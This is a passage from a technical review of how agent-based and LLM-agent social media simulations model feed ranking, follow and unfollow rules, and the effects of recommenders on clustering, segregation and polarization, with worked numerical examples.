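where *t*₀ is a fixed date in December 2005. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 net vote to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. Each such step adds 1 to the score, and so does being posted 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours, later. A post with 100 net votes therefore ties with one that has 10 and is 12.5 hours younger, and with one that has a single vote and is 25 hours younger.

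The time term in the hot score is fixed when a post is submitted, unlike the recency term in the formula for X. Old posts move down the ranking because newer ones start with a higher score. The hot score also does not depend on the reader, so all agents get the same ranking.

How much recency affects the hot score depends on how long the simulation lasts. Over three simulated hours, recency adds 0.24 more to the newest post's score than to the oldest's. The older post can make up the difference with 1.7 times as many votes, so the ranking is close to a plain popularity ranking. Over a week, the same formula gives the newest post an advantage that hardly any number of votes could overcome.

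Downvotes can drastically lower a post's rank. For a post from the summer of 2024, the time term is about 13,000 and takes the sign of the vote balance. The post scores about +13,000 with one more upvote than downvotes, but about −13,000 with one more downvote than upvotes, which puts it below every post with a positive balance. If the votes are level, the sign and the score are both zero. Taken literally, the formula therefore ranks a new post without votes below every post with a positive balance, however old, unless the program gives new posts a vote to start with. In a simulation, the first one or two agents to vote can thus determine whether anyone else sees the post.

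### Recommenders that learn during the run

The modeller writes the formula for each of the rules above, whereas Koley and Digrajkar use a neural network that learns a formula from what users do. Their model is a graph attention network, which describes each item in a network partly through the items connected to it.

The network connects users to the posts they have interacted with. Each user starts with a list of topic interests, and each post with a list of its topics. The network then updates every list with a weighted average of its neighbours' lists, so a user's list comes to reflect the posts they have interacted with, and a post's list its audience. The model learns these weights, called "attention", and gives more weight to neighbours that help more to predict a user's next interaction. It applies the update in two layers, so information can travel two steps, from a post to its readers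 and on to the other posts they liked. Each layer computes eight sets of weights in parallel.

The predicted probability that user *i* will interact with post *j* is σ(*h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ). The dot means multiplying the two final lists number by number and adding the results, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training uses equal numbers of real interactions and random user-post pairs with no interaction. The penalty for each pair is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For example, if the sum is 1.5, the model predicts an interaction with probability 0.82, and the penalty is 0.20 if there was one and 1.70 if there wasn't. The task is link prediction, as in research on account recommendation, applied to links between users and posts.

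At each retraining, the program goes through the data up to 50 times. It sets aside a tenth of the interactions for testing and stops early when the predictions for them no longer improve.

A learned recommender is closer to what platforms do, but it is harder to interpret. Users can only interact with posts they have seen, many of which the recommender showed them. If a user has not interacted with a post, the user may have disliked it or never seen it, and the training treats both cases the same way. The model therefore partly learns its own past behaviour. This is a reason to include such a model when studying feedback between users and algorithms, but it also means that a result can depend on details of the training. That is presumably why Koley and Digrajkar repeated a central experiment with the simple similarity ranker.

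Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySim*, changed what the recommender learns to achieve. Their simulator has LLM agents on X or Weibo and a recommender that can pursue a social goal, such as contact between people who disagree. It treats every pairing of a user with a post as a bet with an unknown payoff. After each round it sees how the user reacted and adjusts its estimates, a method called a contextual bandit. For the goal of contact across viewpoints, the payoff is

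(|*s*₁ − *s*₂|/2) × *h* × max(0, 1 − 4*τ*)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the stances of author and reader between −1 and 1, *h* depends on the type of reaction, and *τ* is the toxicity of the reply on a scale from 0 to 1, as rated by an automatic tool. If author and reader agree completely, the payoff is zero whatever the reader does. If they are at opposite extremes, a civil reply earns the full value of *h*. A reply with toxicity 0.1 earns 60% of that, and anything from 0.25 upwards earns nothing. The best post to recommend is thus one that the reader will disagree with and answer politely.

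The program embeds the user's profile and recent memories, blends the result with the embeddings of the user's neighbours, and uses a neural network to predict the payoff of pairing the user with a post. A second network estimates how much the first may have underrated that pairing. The program ranks pairings by the sum of the two estimates, so it sometimes shows posts it has little data on. Without the second estimate, it might never collect evidence that some users respond well to views that are new to them.

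### Reranking by a language model

A language model can also do the ranking directly. In *MIDSim*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated how news of a leak of reviewers' identities at a machine learning conference spread on Weibo, RedNote and Twitter. They lacked access to the other content competing for attention on those platforms, so they built a substitute pool of posts from each platform's general interest categories and posts on topics close to the leak.

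The program draws an initial list of candidate posts for each user from this pool. It filters the list in stages because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text. During the run, the program adds posts about the leak, and the language model ranks the whole selection by the user's interests and each post's quality.

Ranking posts with a language model needs no formula and can take account of things that an embedding would miss. However, nobody can tell how the model weighs interest against quality, or work out the effect of a small change as they could with the hot score. MIDSim also appears to use the same language model for the recommender and the users. If so, the recommender may predict users' reactions more accurately than any real recommender could, because the same model produces both the predictions and the reactions.

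Liu and colleagues compared their interest-based ranking with popularity-based and random ranking, and found that the interest-based version best reproduced the real spread on all three platforms. However, all the data came from a single event, a story about academic reviewing, which is likely to spread according to users' interests more than most stories do.

### Filling the places

Simulators differ in how they turn a ranking into a feed. Y Social uses a quota to mix in-network and out-of-network posts in one list. OASIS lets the modeller choose the split, and its documentation gives an example with three posts from followed accounts and five recommended ones per refresh. Huang and colleagues use three channels: followed accounts, personalised recommendations and headlines that are the same for everyone. They can also set the probability that each author's posts pass the platform's filter,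 which lets them make particular groups more or less visible without changing the ranking.

Liu and colleagues model the social and algorithmic streams separately, and each reaches an online agent with its own probability. The algorithmic stream always arrives. The social stream, which carries posts from followed accounts, always arrives on Weibo and RedNote but has a probability of only 0.055 on Twitter. Agents also receive notifications and can search for more information. On Twitter and RedNote, simulations with only the algorithmic stream matched the real data more closely than simulations with only the social stream. The Twitter result is weak evidence about the platform itself, because the model so rarely shows agents posts from accounts they follow.

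Feed length varies just as much between models. In MIDSim, the number of recommended posts is random, up to a maximum of five. After the first post, the probability of each further one is between 0.2 and 0.5, so the average is between 1.2 and 1.9 posts. Which recommended posts an agent sees therefore depends almost entirely on what the recommender ranks first. Agents in Gausen and colleagues' model read about 40 posts, so a post ranked tenth still has a good chance of being read.

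Some simulators add randomness after ranking posts. OASIS stores each user's highest-ranked posts in a table and, when the agent refreshes its feed, draws some of them at random. In CAMEL-AI's example settings, the table holds ten posts and a refresh shows five. If the draw is even, the best match and the tenth-best each have a 50% chance of appearing, so the score affects only which posts enter the table. A larger table would weaken the recommender further, even if the scoring formula stayed the same.

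Koley and Digrajkar preserve some of the score's influence by drawing posts with a probability proportional to e^(similarity/*T*). The lower the "temperature" *T*, the more strictly the draw follows the ranking. At *T* = 0.1, a post with similarity 0.9 is 55 times as likely to appear as one with similarity 0.5. At *T* = 1, it is 1.5 times as likely, and even a perfect match has less than three times the chance of a post with no overlap. With hundreds of candidates, such a feed is nearly random. *T* is 1 divided by a parameter called the exploration rate, so despite its name, a higher exploration rate means less exploration.

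Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues choose readers for each post rather than posts for each reader. All of the author's neighbours receive the post, without being ranked. The program draws four extra readers with probabilities proportional to their Jaccard or PageRank scores, or with equal probability if all the scores are zero. Suppose D writes a post in the seven-account network used earlier to compare these scores, and the program draws one extra reader by Jaccard similarity. A is chosen with probability 0.57, and F and G with probability 0.21 each.

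Because posts in this kind of model never compete for places in a feed, every post gets the same number of extra readers, whoever wrote it and however people react. The algorithm can't leave a post unrecommended or make one famous, so the model can't be used to study how feeds concentrate attention.

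## How a simulated user decides whom to follow

A recommender can show an agent an account, but the follow graph changes only if the agent then follows it. The rule for accepting suggestions therefore limits how far any recommender can reshape the network. Some modellers have agents accept every suggestion. Others make a follow more likely the more similar the two accounts are, or allow it only if their opinions are within a certain distance of each other. In simulations with LLM agents, a language model reads an account's profile, and often some of its posts, and decides whether to follow it.

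### Formulas for accepting a suggestion

In the models of Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues and of Dantas Franco and colleagues, agents accept every suggestion, so the new ties have exactly the same make-up as the suggestions. This makes the recommender's effect easy to see, but it leaves out users who ignore suggestions.

Koley and Digrajkar use a probability instead. When an agent comes across another account, through a recommendation or by engaging with its posts, it follows that account with probability

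*p* = σ(−1 + 2 × similarity + engagement)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), the same function that turns their recommender's scores into probabilities. Similarity compares the two agents' topic interests, and engagement measures their past interaction on a scale from 0 to 1. With no past engagement, a similarity of 0.2 gives σ(−0.6), or about 0.35, and a similarity of 0.9 gives σ(0.8), or about 0.69. Full engagement raises these probabilities to 0.60 and 0.86.

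Koley and Digrajkar chose the three coefficients by trying whole numbers from −2 to 2 and keeping the combination that best matched how link formation varied with similarity on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. However, a record of links doesn't show which accounts people saw but didn't follow, so it is better evidence for the effect of similarity than for the overall level of *p*. That level is high, since even an account with no similarity and no past engagement has a 27% chance of gaining a follower at each encounter.

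With such a high minimum, repeated exposure can outweigh the agent's preferences. If every encounter is a new chance to follow, the probabilities of 0.35 and 0.69 rise to 0.89 and 0.997 after five encounters. An agent that was twice as likely to follow the similar account at the first encounter will probably end up following both.

In Zhao and colleagues' model, an agent may follow the author of a recommended post only if the post's opinion is within 0.45 of the agent's own. An agent with opinion 0.2 may therefore follow the author of a post at 0.6 but not one at 0.7. Each follow replaces a tie to an account the agent disagrees with, and an agent makes this swap with probability *q* per step. Each agent starts out following about 15 accounts, roughly nine of which are too far from its own opinion. If opinions did not change, an agent could replace all nine in nine steps at *q* = 1, but would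 need about 1,800 steps at *q* = 0.005, the lowest value tested.

Even a random recommender hardly slows this process. It shows each agent ten posts per step, and about 40% of random posts are close enough at the start, so nearly every agent finds at least one acceptable author. The recommender mainly affects which acceptable account the agent gets.

To compare the three rules, suppose a recommender shows an agent some accounts with similarity 0.9 and others with similarity 0.2, and the agent has never engaged with any of them. The threshold rule allows the agent to follow only the similar accounts. The table gives the share of new ties that go to similar accounts.

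| Follow rule | Both shown equally often | Nine similar accounts shown for each dissimilar one |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50% | 90% |
| Probability rises with similarity | 66% | 95% |
| Threshold | 100% | 100% |

The same change of recommender shifts the result by 40 percentage points, by nearly 30, or not at all. Consistent with this, when Koley and Digrajkar switched off the agents' preference for similar accounts, clustering fell almost to its level in runs without a recommender.

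### Unfollowing

If agents can follow but not unfollow, the network can only grow denser, and the measured segregation depends on when the modeller stops the run. Suppose that in each step a pair of similar agents without a tie has a 0.2% chance of forming one, and a dissimilar pair has a 0.1% chance. After 100 steps, 18% of similar pairs and about 10% of dissimilar pairs have ties. After 3,000 steps, the figures are 99.8% and 95%, so the network barely reflects the agents' preference for similar accounts.

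Now suppose each tie also has a 3% chance of ending in each step. The share of pairs with a tie settles at *f*/(*f* + *u*), where *f* is the chance of forming a tie and *u* is the chance of ending one. That gives 6.3% for similar pairs and 3.2% for dissimilar ones, so the preference stays visible however long the run lasts.

Koley and Digrajkar write that their agents form and dissolve ties, but they give no rule for dissolving them. In their runs with 100 agents, density settles at about 0.025, or 2.5 ties per agent. Agents follow at least 27% of the accounts they come across, so the network could stay that sparse only if agents rarely came across new accounts or if some unstated process removed ties.

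In Zhao and colleagues' model, an agent keeps following an account it disagrees with until the recommender shows it a suitable replacement, then swaps one for the other. This keeps the number of ties constant but makes unfollowing depend on the recommender. Once an agent no longer follows anyone it disagrees with, it stops changing its ties, whatever the recommender shows it.

Agents can also sort themselves into camps by choosing only whom to drop. *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025; later version in *Nature Communications*, October 2026) simulated 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents discussing a political issue. Each agent decides only whether to keep talking to its current partner. If it declines, the program assigns it a random new one. Every conversation automatically creates a tie, which is close to having agents accept everyone.

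Agents can become segregated even when they meet at random. Suppose half of an agent's new partners share its views. After each conversation, the agent drops a like-minded partner 10% of the time and any other partner 40% of the time. Like-minded partners then stay four times as long on average, so 80% of the agent's conversations are with them.

In Piao and colleagues' simulation, the share of interactions within the same political camp rose by 157% to 383%, depending on the issue, and ended between 49% and 88%. Changes of opinion account for part of this rise. At the start, 40% of agents were neutral, so about 18% of interactions would have been within a camp under random pairing. If all the neutral agents had taken sides in equal numbers, that share would have been 50%. Contact between the camps is better evidence that agents were selective. In the polarized networks, 7 to 10% of interactions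 were between opponents and 55 to 82% were between allies, whereas random pairing of two equal camps would make these shares equal. The prompts contained no instruction to prefer one's own side. The simulation used GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 gave comparable results, but all three models are several generations old.

A language model can also handle both follows and unfollows. In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues use one to rewire the network, write the posts and update the opinions. According to *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), they validated the method on three real datasets.

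### How language models choose by party

The modeller knows how strongly agents prefer similar accounts when a formula makes the choice, but someone has to measure this preference when a language model does. *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024) measured it for six models that are now outdated. The study used 50 personas, each with a gender, age, ethnicity, religion and political party. The language model took on one persona at a time and picked friends from a list of the others.

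With GPT-3.5 Turbo, ties across party lines were 82% rarer than under random mixing, or 66% rarer when the list also showed the friendships formed so far. The comparable figure for real Twitter users was 47%, which may be too high because it came from people who follow politicians. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, no ties crossed party lines, and the network split in two.

Party is correlated with religion and ethnicity, so the models might have been responding to those instead. Chang and colleagues shuffled the traits among the personas to remove the correlation, and party still mattered most. When they asked GPT-3.5 for its reasons, its answers mentioned party 87% of the time and religion 43% of the time, although a model's stated reasons do not always match what determined its choices. Giving the personas interests did not reduce the effect of party, because the model had also generated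 the interests, and it gave "social justice" to 62.5% of the Democrats and 0.2% of the Republicans. The models seemed to understate homophily by ethnicity and religion, so they do not exaggerate every kind of similarity.

A newer test, *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026), had more mixed results. The researchers based 100 personas on respondents to an American election survey, who had reported how many of their friends and family were Democrats and how many were Republicans, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). They generated 1,000 networks with five open models, all from 2024, and compared each persona's chosen friends with the real respondent's answers.

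Both sizes of Llama 3.1 and the larger Qwen 2.5 gave personas too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. The larger Llama's errors exceeded one point on the five-point scale. Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen mainly gave personas too few Republican friends, even when the persona was a Republican. Larger models were not consistently closer to the survey.

Some of the apparent separation may come from how Tonin and colleagues converted friendships to the survey's scale. A persona with 15% Republican friends gets a score of 1 ("none"), but a real person with a few Republican friends could not truthfully give that answer. But they used the same conversion for all five models, so it can't explain why the models' errors differ.

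The format of the prompt also affected the answers. When asked about one candidate at a time, Mistral 7B accepted nearly everyone. When the models picked from lists, they chose fewer friends as the lists grew from 5 to 50 names, and the two Llama models sorted more strongly by vote. Three models also sorted more strongly when the persona's description began with the vote rather than ended with it. A simulated platform that shows 50 suggestions at once could therefore become more segregated than one that shows five at a time, even with the same agents and candidates.

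Requiring both agents to pick each other has a similar effect. Suppose an agent picks a given member of its own party with probability 0.3 and a given member of the other party with probability 0.1. One-way follows then favour its own party by three to one. If ties must be mutual, the probabilities are 0.09 and 0.01, and the ratio is nine to one. In Tonin and colleagues' networks, counting only mutual choices separated the parties more clearly for all five models.

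### Choices on a platform of LLM agents

In these tests, the personas choose friends once, from a list. On Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all LLM agents, the agents search for topics, read trending posts, and follow and unfollow each other over months. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) examined 32,000 of these agents and found that they were 1.91 times as likely to follow accounts whose posts resembled their own.

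They measured how similar two agents were at the moment one followed the other. Connected agents also grew more alike, with their similarity rising about sixfold in a year, so a later measurement would have counted their influence on each other as a preference for similar accounts.

Even so, the figure of 1.91 combines what agents preferred with what they saw. For example, an agent that searches for posts about cats will mostly see accounts that write about cats. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that the platform's agents ran on a pool of different models, so the figure is an average over those models.

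### Popularity and names

LLM agents also respond to factors other than similarity. In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) had GPT-3.5 agents join a network one by one. Each newcomer had to connect to a fixed number of accounts from a randomly ordered list. The list showed only each account's name, which was a random three-character string, and its current number of ties. A few accounts ended up with the vast majority of ties.

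A simulated user's choice of whom to follow can depend on the accounts' names. De Marzo and colleagues hid the tie counts so that agents could not favour popular accounts, but some accounts still became far more popular than others, including some that had joined late. This happened because GPT-3.5 favoured certain strings of characters. To remove this bias, the researchers reassigned the names at random before each choice.

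| | Fixed names | Names reassigned each time |
|---|---|---|
| Tie counts shown | A few hubs hold most ties | Scale-free network |
| Tie counts hidden | Unequal, but unrelated to an account's age | Close to a random network |

In a scale-free network, the number of accounts with *k* ties falls as a power of *k*. The exponent here was 1.93, so accounts with twice as many ties were a little over a quarter as common. This pattern results when an account's chance of gaining a tie is proportional to the number it already has.

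The particular names that GPT-3.5 favored no longer matter, but in any simulation that shows agents account names, the agents could choose whom to follow based on those names. Some experiments try to reduce inequality by hiding follower counts, but this would not remove hubs that are popular because of their names. Researchers could identify these hubs by reassigning names among the accounts and checking whether popularity moves with the names.

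### Mistaking the agents' preferences for the recommender's effect

If simulated users prefer their own party too strongly, that preference can hide the recommender's effect. Based on Chang and colleagues' figures for Twitter, a user was about 2.7 times as likely to have a tie with a given member of their own party as with a given member of the other party. For GPT-3.5 agents choosing from a plain list, the ratio was about 10.

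If a recommender showed both parties equally often, users with the Twitter ratio would form 73% of their ties within their own party, and the GPT-3.5 agents would form 91%. If it showed them their own party three times as often as the other, the shares would rise to 89% and 97%. The biased recommender would add 16 points among the users but only 6 among the agents, who were already close to fully segregated. GPT-4o agents formed no ties across party lines in the test, so the bias would add nothing for them.

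The same agents can also lead a researcher to overestimate the recommender's effect. A researcher who compares the 97% with the 50% expected from random mixing might attribute all 47 points to the recommender, although 41 of them come from the agents' own preference. A control run with the same agents and a random recommender would prevent this mistake, but it would not recover the 10 points lost because the agents are more partisan than the users. The true gap may be even wider, because the Twitter ratio includes any effect of Twitter's own suggestions.

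Agents that accept almost anyone, as Mistral 7B did when it saw one candidate at a time, would instead make the simulation overstate the recommender's effect on real users. Their ties would match the suggestions, so the within-party share would rise from 50% to 75%.

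## Effects on clustering and group segregation

In simulations, suggesting accounts that share friends with the user usually increases clustering. Its effect on segregation between groups is less predictable. It depends largely on how segregated the network was at the start, what the researchers compared the recommender with, and whether agents prefer their own group or change their opinions during the run.

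One test by Zhao and colleagues shows that clustering can rise without a similar rise in segregation. They ran their model 100 times with posts from accounts that share many neighbours with the reader, and 100 times with random posts. The shared-neighbour runs ended with 60% more closed triads, in which one agent follows two others and one of those two follows the other. The other measures, including segregation by opinion, hardly differed.

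### Closing triangles across two groups

Suppose a network has two groups of equal size, and a share *s* of each user's ties stays within their own group. A friend's friend belongs to the user's own group if both ties stay within a group or both cross between groups, so the probability is *s*² + (1 − *s*)². Zhao and colleagues also use this formula for divided networks. When *s* is 80%, the probability is 68%.

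Friend-of-a-friend suggestions are thus less segregated than the existing ties but more segregated than random suggestions, of which 50% would be within the group. If the network doubles its ties by accepting friend-of-a-friend suggestions, the within-group share falls from 80% to 74%. Adding the same number of random ties would reduce segregation further, lowering the share to 65%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, make this point about theoretical work by Abebe and colleagues and criticise simulations that use only the starting network for comparison. In their own model, newcomers meet strangers and friends of friends without any algorithm. The researchers switch recommendations on for a limited period and compare the result with the same network grown without recommendations. This comparison also captures an indirect effect. An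 accepted recommendation gives other accounts a new friend of a friend, whom they may later meet without a recommendation, so the recommender can keep affecting the network after the platform switches it off.

Closing triangles can also increase segregation compared with the starting network, for instance if the recommender strongly favours candidates with many shared friends. In the formula of Dantas Franco and colleagues, the exponent η sets the strength of this preference. The table shows the share of suggestions that stay within the group, assuming each pair of accounts has exactly the number of shared friends expected for its groups.

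| Existing ties within groups | Suggestions within groups, η = 1 | Suggestions within groups, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 56% |
| 70% | 58% | 72% |
| 80% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% |

With η at 1, suggestions are always more mixed than the existing ties. With η at 3, they are more mixed if 60% of ties are within groups, but more segregated if 70% are. The same algorithm can therefore bring groups together in one network and separate them in another. Real networks would not have such a sharp threshold, because some pairs have more shared friends than others by chance.

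Agents' own preferences can have the same effect. Suppose that *s* is 80% and η is 1, but agents accept suggestions from their own group three times as often as other suggestions. Then 86% of new ties are within the group. If agents keep replacing random old ties with these new ones, the network approaches complete segregation, because each like-minded friend adds more like-minded friends of friends who can be suggested. With random suggestions and the same preference, the share of ties within the group would level off at 75%. *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025), which uses a model by Asikainen and colleagues, calls the combination of this preference and friend-of-friend suggestions a "homophily amplifier".

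Dantas Franco and colleagues point out a conflict in earlier research. Abebe and colleagues found that closing triangles reduces segregation, while Asikainen and colleagues found that it increases homophily. The results probably differ because only Asikainen and colleagues' model has agents that prefer their own group.

### Divided communities without a preference

In Santos, Lelkes and Levin's model, recommendations based on shared friends can divide a population even though no agent avoids disagreement. In an article for the UvA Institute for Advanced Study, they describe the result as tight-knit communities that can hold diverging opinions indefinitely.

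Dantas Franco and colleagues include this model as a special case of theirs. After each round of replacing ties, all agents update their opinions at once:

new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × average of tanh(0.3 × neighbour's opinion)

The tanh function keeps each neighbour's influence between −1 and 1. If all agents agree, their common opinion settles at about +9.95 or −9.95 on a scale from −10 to 10. With random suggestions, the whole population reaches consensus at one of these two extremes, so any lasting division must come from the recommender.

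The division begins when some agents, by chance, have slightly more friends in common than others. The recommender adds ties among them, while random deletion gradually removes their ties to everyone else. Each cluster then hears mostly from its own members and becomes more extreme in whichever direction it happens to lean. If two clusters lean in opposite directions and have lost contact, nothing brings them back together.

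In simulations averaged over 50 runs, a recommender based on shared friends divided the population only when its exponent η was above 1. A recommender based on similar opinions did so at a lower strength, with its exponent near 1. Strong opinion matching split the network into two separate pieces of about equal size, while strong matching by shared friends produced one large majority and many small opposing communities.

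Dantas Franco and colleagues measure polarization by the standard deviation of opinions, which depends on the relative sizes of the camps. Two equal camps at +9.95 and −9.95 have a standard deviation of 9.95. If one camp has 90% of the agents, the standard deviation falls to 6.0, although everyone's opinion is just as extreme. The lower polarization under shared-friend recommendations therefore partly reflects unequal camps.

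Adding a weak preference for shared friends to strong opinion matching had the opposite effect. It kept the network connected and opinions less extreme, as long as opinion matching had between half and three quarters of the total weight. Above three quarters, the camps drew apart and became more extreme again.

The small constant ε in the formula, which gives strangers some chance of being suggested, may account for much of this. Suppose ε is 0.01 and an agent can choose among 50 accounts with one shared friend and 400 with none. Strangers then make up 45% of suggestions when η is 0.5, 7% when η is 1, and about one in 120,000 when η is 3. Opinions were least extreme with η below 0.4, where the recommender is close to random. The benefit may therefore come largely from contact with strangers rather than from connecting agents who share a friend.

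### The homophily already in the network

Cinus and colleagues varied two settings of the starting network, which had 400 agents divided into communities and about 5,500 one-way ties. One setting, from 0.2 to 0.8, was the probability that an agent held its community's opinion instead of a random one. The other, from 0.05 to 0.95, controlled how much ties stayed within communities. Agents were more likely to accept suggestions with high scores, and they dropped a random tie for each one they added.

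The researchers compared each recommender with no recommender over 500 runs. They used two rules for how agents change their opinions. Under one, agents move towards others whose opinions are already close. Under the other, they learn about a factual question from each other's experiments. The main patterns were the same under both rules.

All the recommenders made neighbours' opinions more alike when most agents shared their community's opinion but many ties still ran between communities. In such a network, a recommender that links members of the same community usually links agents who agree, and it has many mixed ties to replace. The effect was small or slightly negative when opinions were unrelated to communities, and in that case shared friends reveal little about who agrees with whom.

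In networks already divided into communities, the effect mostly disappeared or reversed. Recommendations based on Jaccard similarity usually made no significant difference. Personalised PageRank and SALSA, which can suggest more distant accounts, sometimes reduced the similarity between neighbours by mixing communities. An idealised recommender that matched opinions directly tended to increase that similarity whatever the starting network.

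The starting network also affects how much it matters which ties agents drop. For agents that move towards similar opinions, the table shows how much PageRank changes the correlation between their opinions and those of their neighbours, compared with no recommender.

| Opinions at the start | Ties between communities | Random tie dropped | Disagreeing tie more likely dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly individual | Many | −0.03 | +0.64 |
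| Mostly individual | Few | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Mostly shared within communities | Many | +0.08 | +0.76 |
| Mostly shared within communities | Few | 0.00 | +0.08 |

The correlation can range from −1 to 1, so PageRank's own effect was small even in the most favourable case. Dropping disagreeing accounts had a much larger effect. Each swap tends to remove a tie to someone with a different view, so the share of like-minded neighbours rises even if the replacements have mixed views. In the last row, agents had few ties to disagreeing accounts left to drop.

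The results differ under another measure, the controversy score used by Cinus and colleagues. They divide the network into two sides by opinion and start random walks on both. The score is the product of the two sides' probabilities that a walk stays on its starting side, minus the product of their probabilities that it crosses. If walks from either side stay there 80% of the time, the score is (0.8 × 0.8) − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.60.

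PageRank increased this score by 0.13 in networks with many ties between communities, whether or not community members shared opinions. The increase was only 0.02 to 0.03 in networks with few such ties. Jaccard similarity slightly lowered the score except in networks that were already polarized. PageRank also uses random walks, so it tends to add ties along the routes that the score measures. Reporting only one of the two measures could easily lead to a different conclusion about which recommender is more harmful.

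*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) varied homophily separately for a majority and a minority in networks where a few accounts have most of the ties. Two of the recommenders kept increasing the share of ties within groups, including when the minority was more homophilic.

In *The echoes from social media*, Chueca Del Cerro (2026) found that filtering information by agreement contributed most to creating echo chambers in networks that were initially random. Such a filter doesn't have to infer agreement from shared friends, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that recommenders need existing homophily. Its effect resembles that of the recommender that matched opinions directly. Chueca Del Cerro also found that echo chambers present at the start did not always survive filtering.

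### Breaking into many pieces

In Veider and colleagues' model, almost every run ended with agents tied only to others who agreed with them, with or without a limit on how far agents could search. The limit affected how many separate pieces the network broke into.

The 100 agents began with randomly assigned opinions, half on each side, and had an average of four ties each in the main comparisons. When agents could connect to anyone who agreed with them and moved ties often, the network split into two pieces of about equal size. When they could connect only to friends of friends, it broke into many small pieces, and many agents ended up with no ties.

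Suppose a network consists of a blue cluster, a red cluster and another blue cluster, connected in a row. As agents replace ties to the other color, both blue clusters lose contact with the red one. If agents can search the whole network, a blue agent in one cluster can still connect to a blue agent in the other, so the network splits into one blue piece and one red piece. If they can search only among friends of friends, the two blue clusters can't find each other once their link through the red cluster is gone, so the network splits into three pieces.

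Under the friend-of-a-friend rule, separate pieces of the network can never rejoin, because every new tie connects two agents in the same piece. A single agent can also become permanently isolated. If an agent's only neighbour moves their tie to someone else, the agent has no friends left and is nobody's friend of a friend. If agents searched the whole network instead, another agent could still find it.

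The most common size of the small pieces depended on the starting network. It was about eight agents in a "small-world" network, where most of an agent's neighbours are connected to each other. It was about 18 in a random network and about 37 in a network with a few highly connected agents.

With unrestricted search, the network stayed mostly connected until agents moved ties often enough, then split abruptly. With the friend-of-a-friend rule, small groups and single agents broke away even when agents moved ties infrequently, and the largest connected group shrank gradually. Tests with 200 and 400 agents gave similar results.

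The two opinions also stayed closer to an even split under the friend-of-a-friend rule, because people in separate pieces of the network can no longer persuade each other. The paper's conclusion has the opposite result, evidently by mistake, since it contradicts the paper's results and definition of polarization.

Dantas Franco and colleagues used a different rule for opinions, and their result supports the same mechanism. Their opinion-based recommender can connect like-minded agents anywhere in the network, and the network splits into two disconnected pieces. When the recommender instead strongly favors agents with shared friends, it rarely suggests anyone outside an agent's own piece, and the network splits into many. Cinus and colleagues could not have observed this splitting because they limited the number of recommendations to keep the network connected.

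Real platforms' networks probably fragment much less. Agents with four ties can easily lose their last connection to the rest of the network, and Veider and colleagues found that networks split into fewer pieces when agents had more ties. Real users can also find accounts through search, reposts and contacts outside the platform, any of which could reconnect groups that a friend-of-a-friend rule keeps apart.

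### Which comes first, segregation or polarization

Zhao and colleagues studied the order of events. Their 500 agents start in a random network with opinions spread evenly across the scale. The researchers compared a content-based recommender, which shows posts with opinions close to the reader's, with a link-based one, which relies on shared neighbours. They ran each of 1,024 combinations of settings 36 times.

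Opinions can move apart while agents still follow people on both sides, with the ties between the camps disappearing later. Agents can also start by replacing the accounts they disagree with, and opinions separate afterwards. The order depends mainly on how fast agents change their opinions compared with their ties.

Either polarization or segregation can come first, even with random recommendations. In two examples, agents replaced an account they disagreed with with probability 0.025 per step, or about once in 40 steps. Polarization came first when agents' opinions moved 5% of the way towards the average acceptable post in each step, and segregation came first when they moved 0.5% of the way. If that average did not change, an agent would cover half the distance in 14 steps in the first example, before most agents had replaced anyone. In the second, it would take 138 steps, enough time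 to replace three or four accounts.

The content-based recommender can change the order by slowing opinion change. At the start, an agent finds about six of the 15 accounts it follows acceptable. If their posts differ from its opinion by *d* on average, adding ten recommended posts that match its opinion almost exactly reduces the average difference to 6*d*/16, or less than 0.4*d*. Random posts would leave the average at about *d*, since the acceptable ones would differ from the agent's opinion as much as those from followed accounts. With the content-based recommender, the agent therefore changes its opinion less than half as fast, but it can still replace accounts at the usual rate.

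To measure which comes first, Zhao and colleagues plot segregation against polarization during a run and calculate the area under the curve. For a run that ends polarized, the result is near 1 if segregation is complete before opinions diverge, near 0 if opinions diverge first, and 0.5 if both rise together. They use 0.6 as the dividing line because few runs have values close to it.

When agents changed ties and opinions at comparable rates, content-based recommendation tended to produce segregation before polarization, while link-based recommendation more often led to polarization first. However, in some cases where opinions changed much faster than ties, content-based recommendation made polarization more likely to come first. The authors attribute this to opinion camps merging abruptly through indirect influence.

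In runs that ended in agreement, content-based recommendation also made agents less likely to become strongly polarized before agreeing, at least when they changed their ties as fast as they changed their opinions, or faster.

Clustering was highest in runs where segregation came before polarization. With content-based recommendation, these runs ended with 123% more closed triads than runs where polarization came first. With link-based recommendation, the difference was 17%. Among the runs with segregation first, content-based recommendation produced 7% more closed triads than link-based recommendation, even though the content-based algorithm does not use shared neighbours. Agents with nearly the same opinion receive posts from the same few accounts, so they end up following each other and the same people.

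Runs classified as segregation first almost always ended in consensus without reposting, but many ended in separate camps with it. However, the classification is less certain for runs that end in consensus than for runs that end polarized. Polarization returns to a low level in a run that ends in consensus, so the formula printed in the paper should give a value near zero or below, but the paper reports high values for many of these runs. The program evidently calculates the index in some other way.

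### Why the results differ

The starting networks, comparisons and rules for ties account for most of the apparent contradictions.

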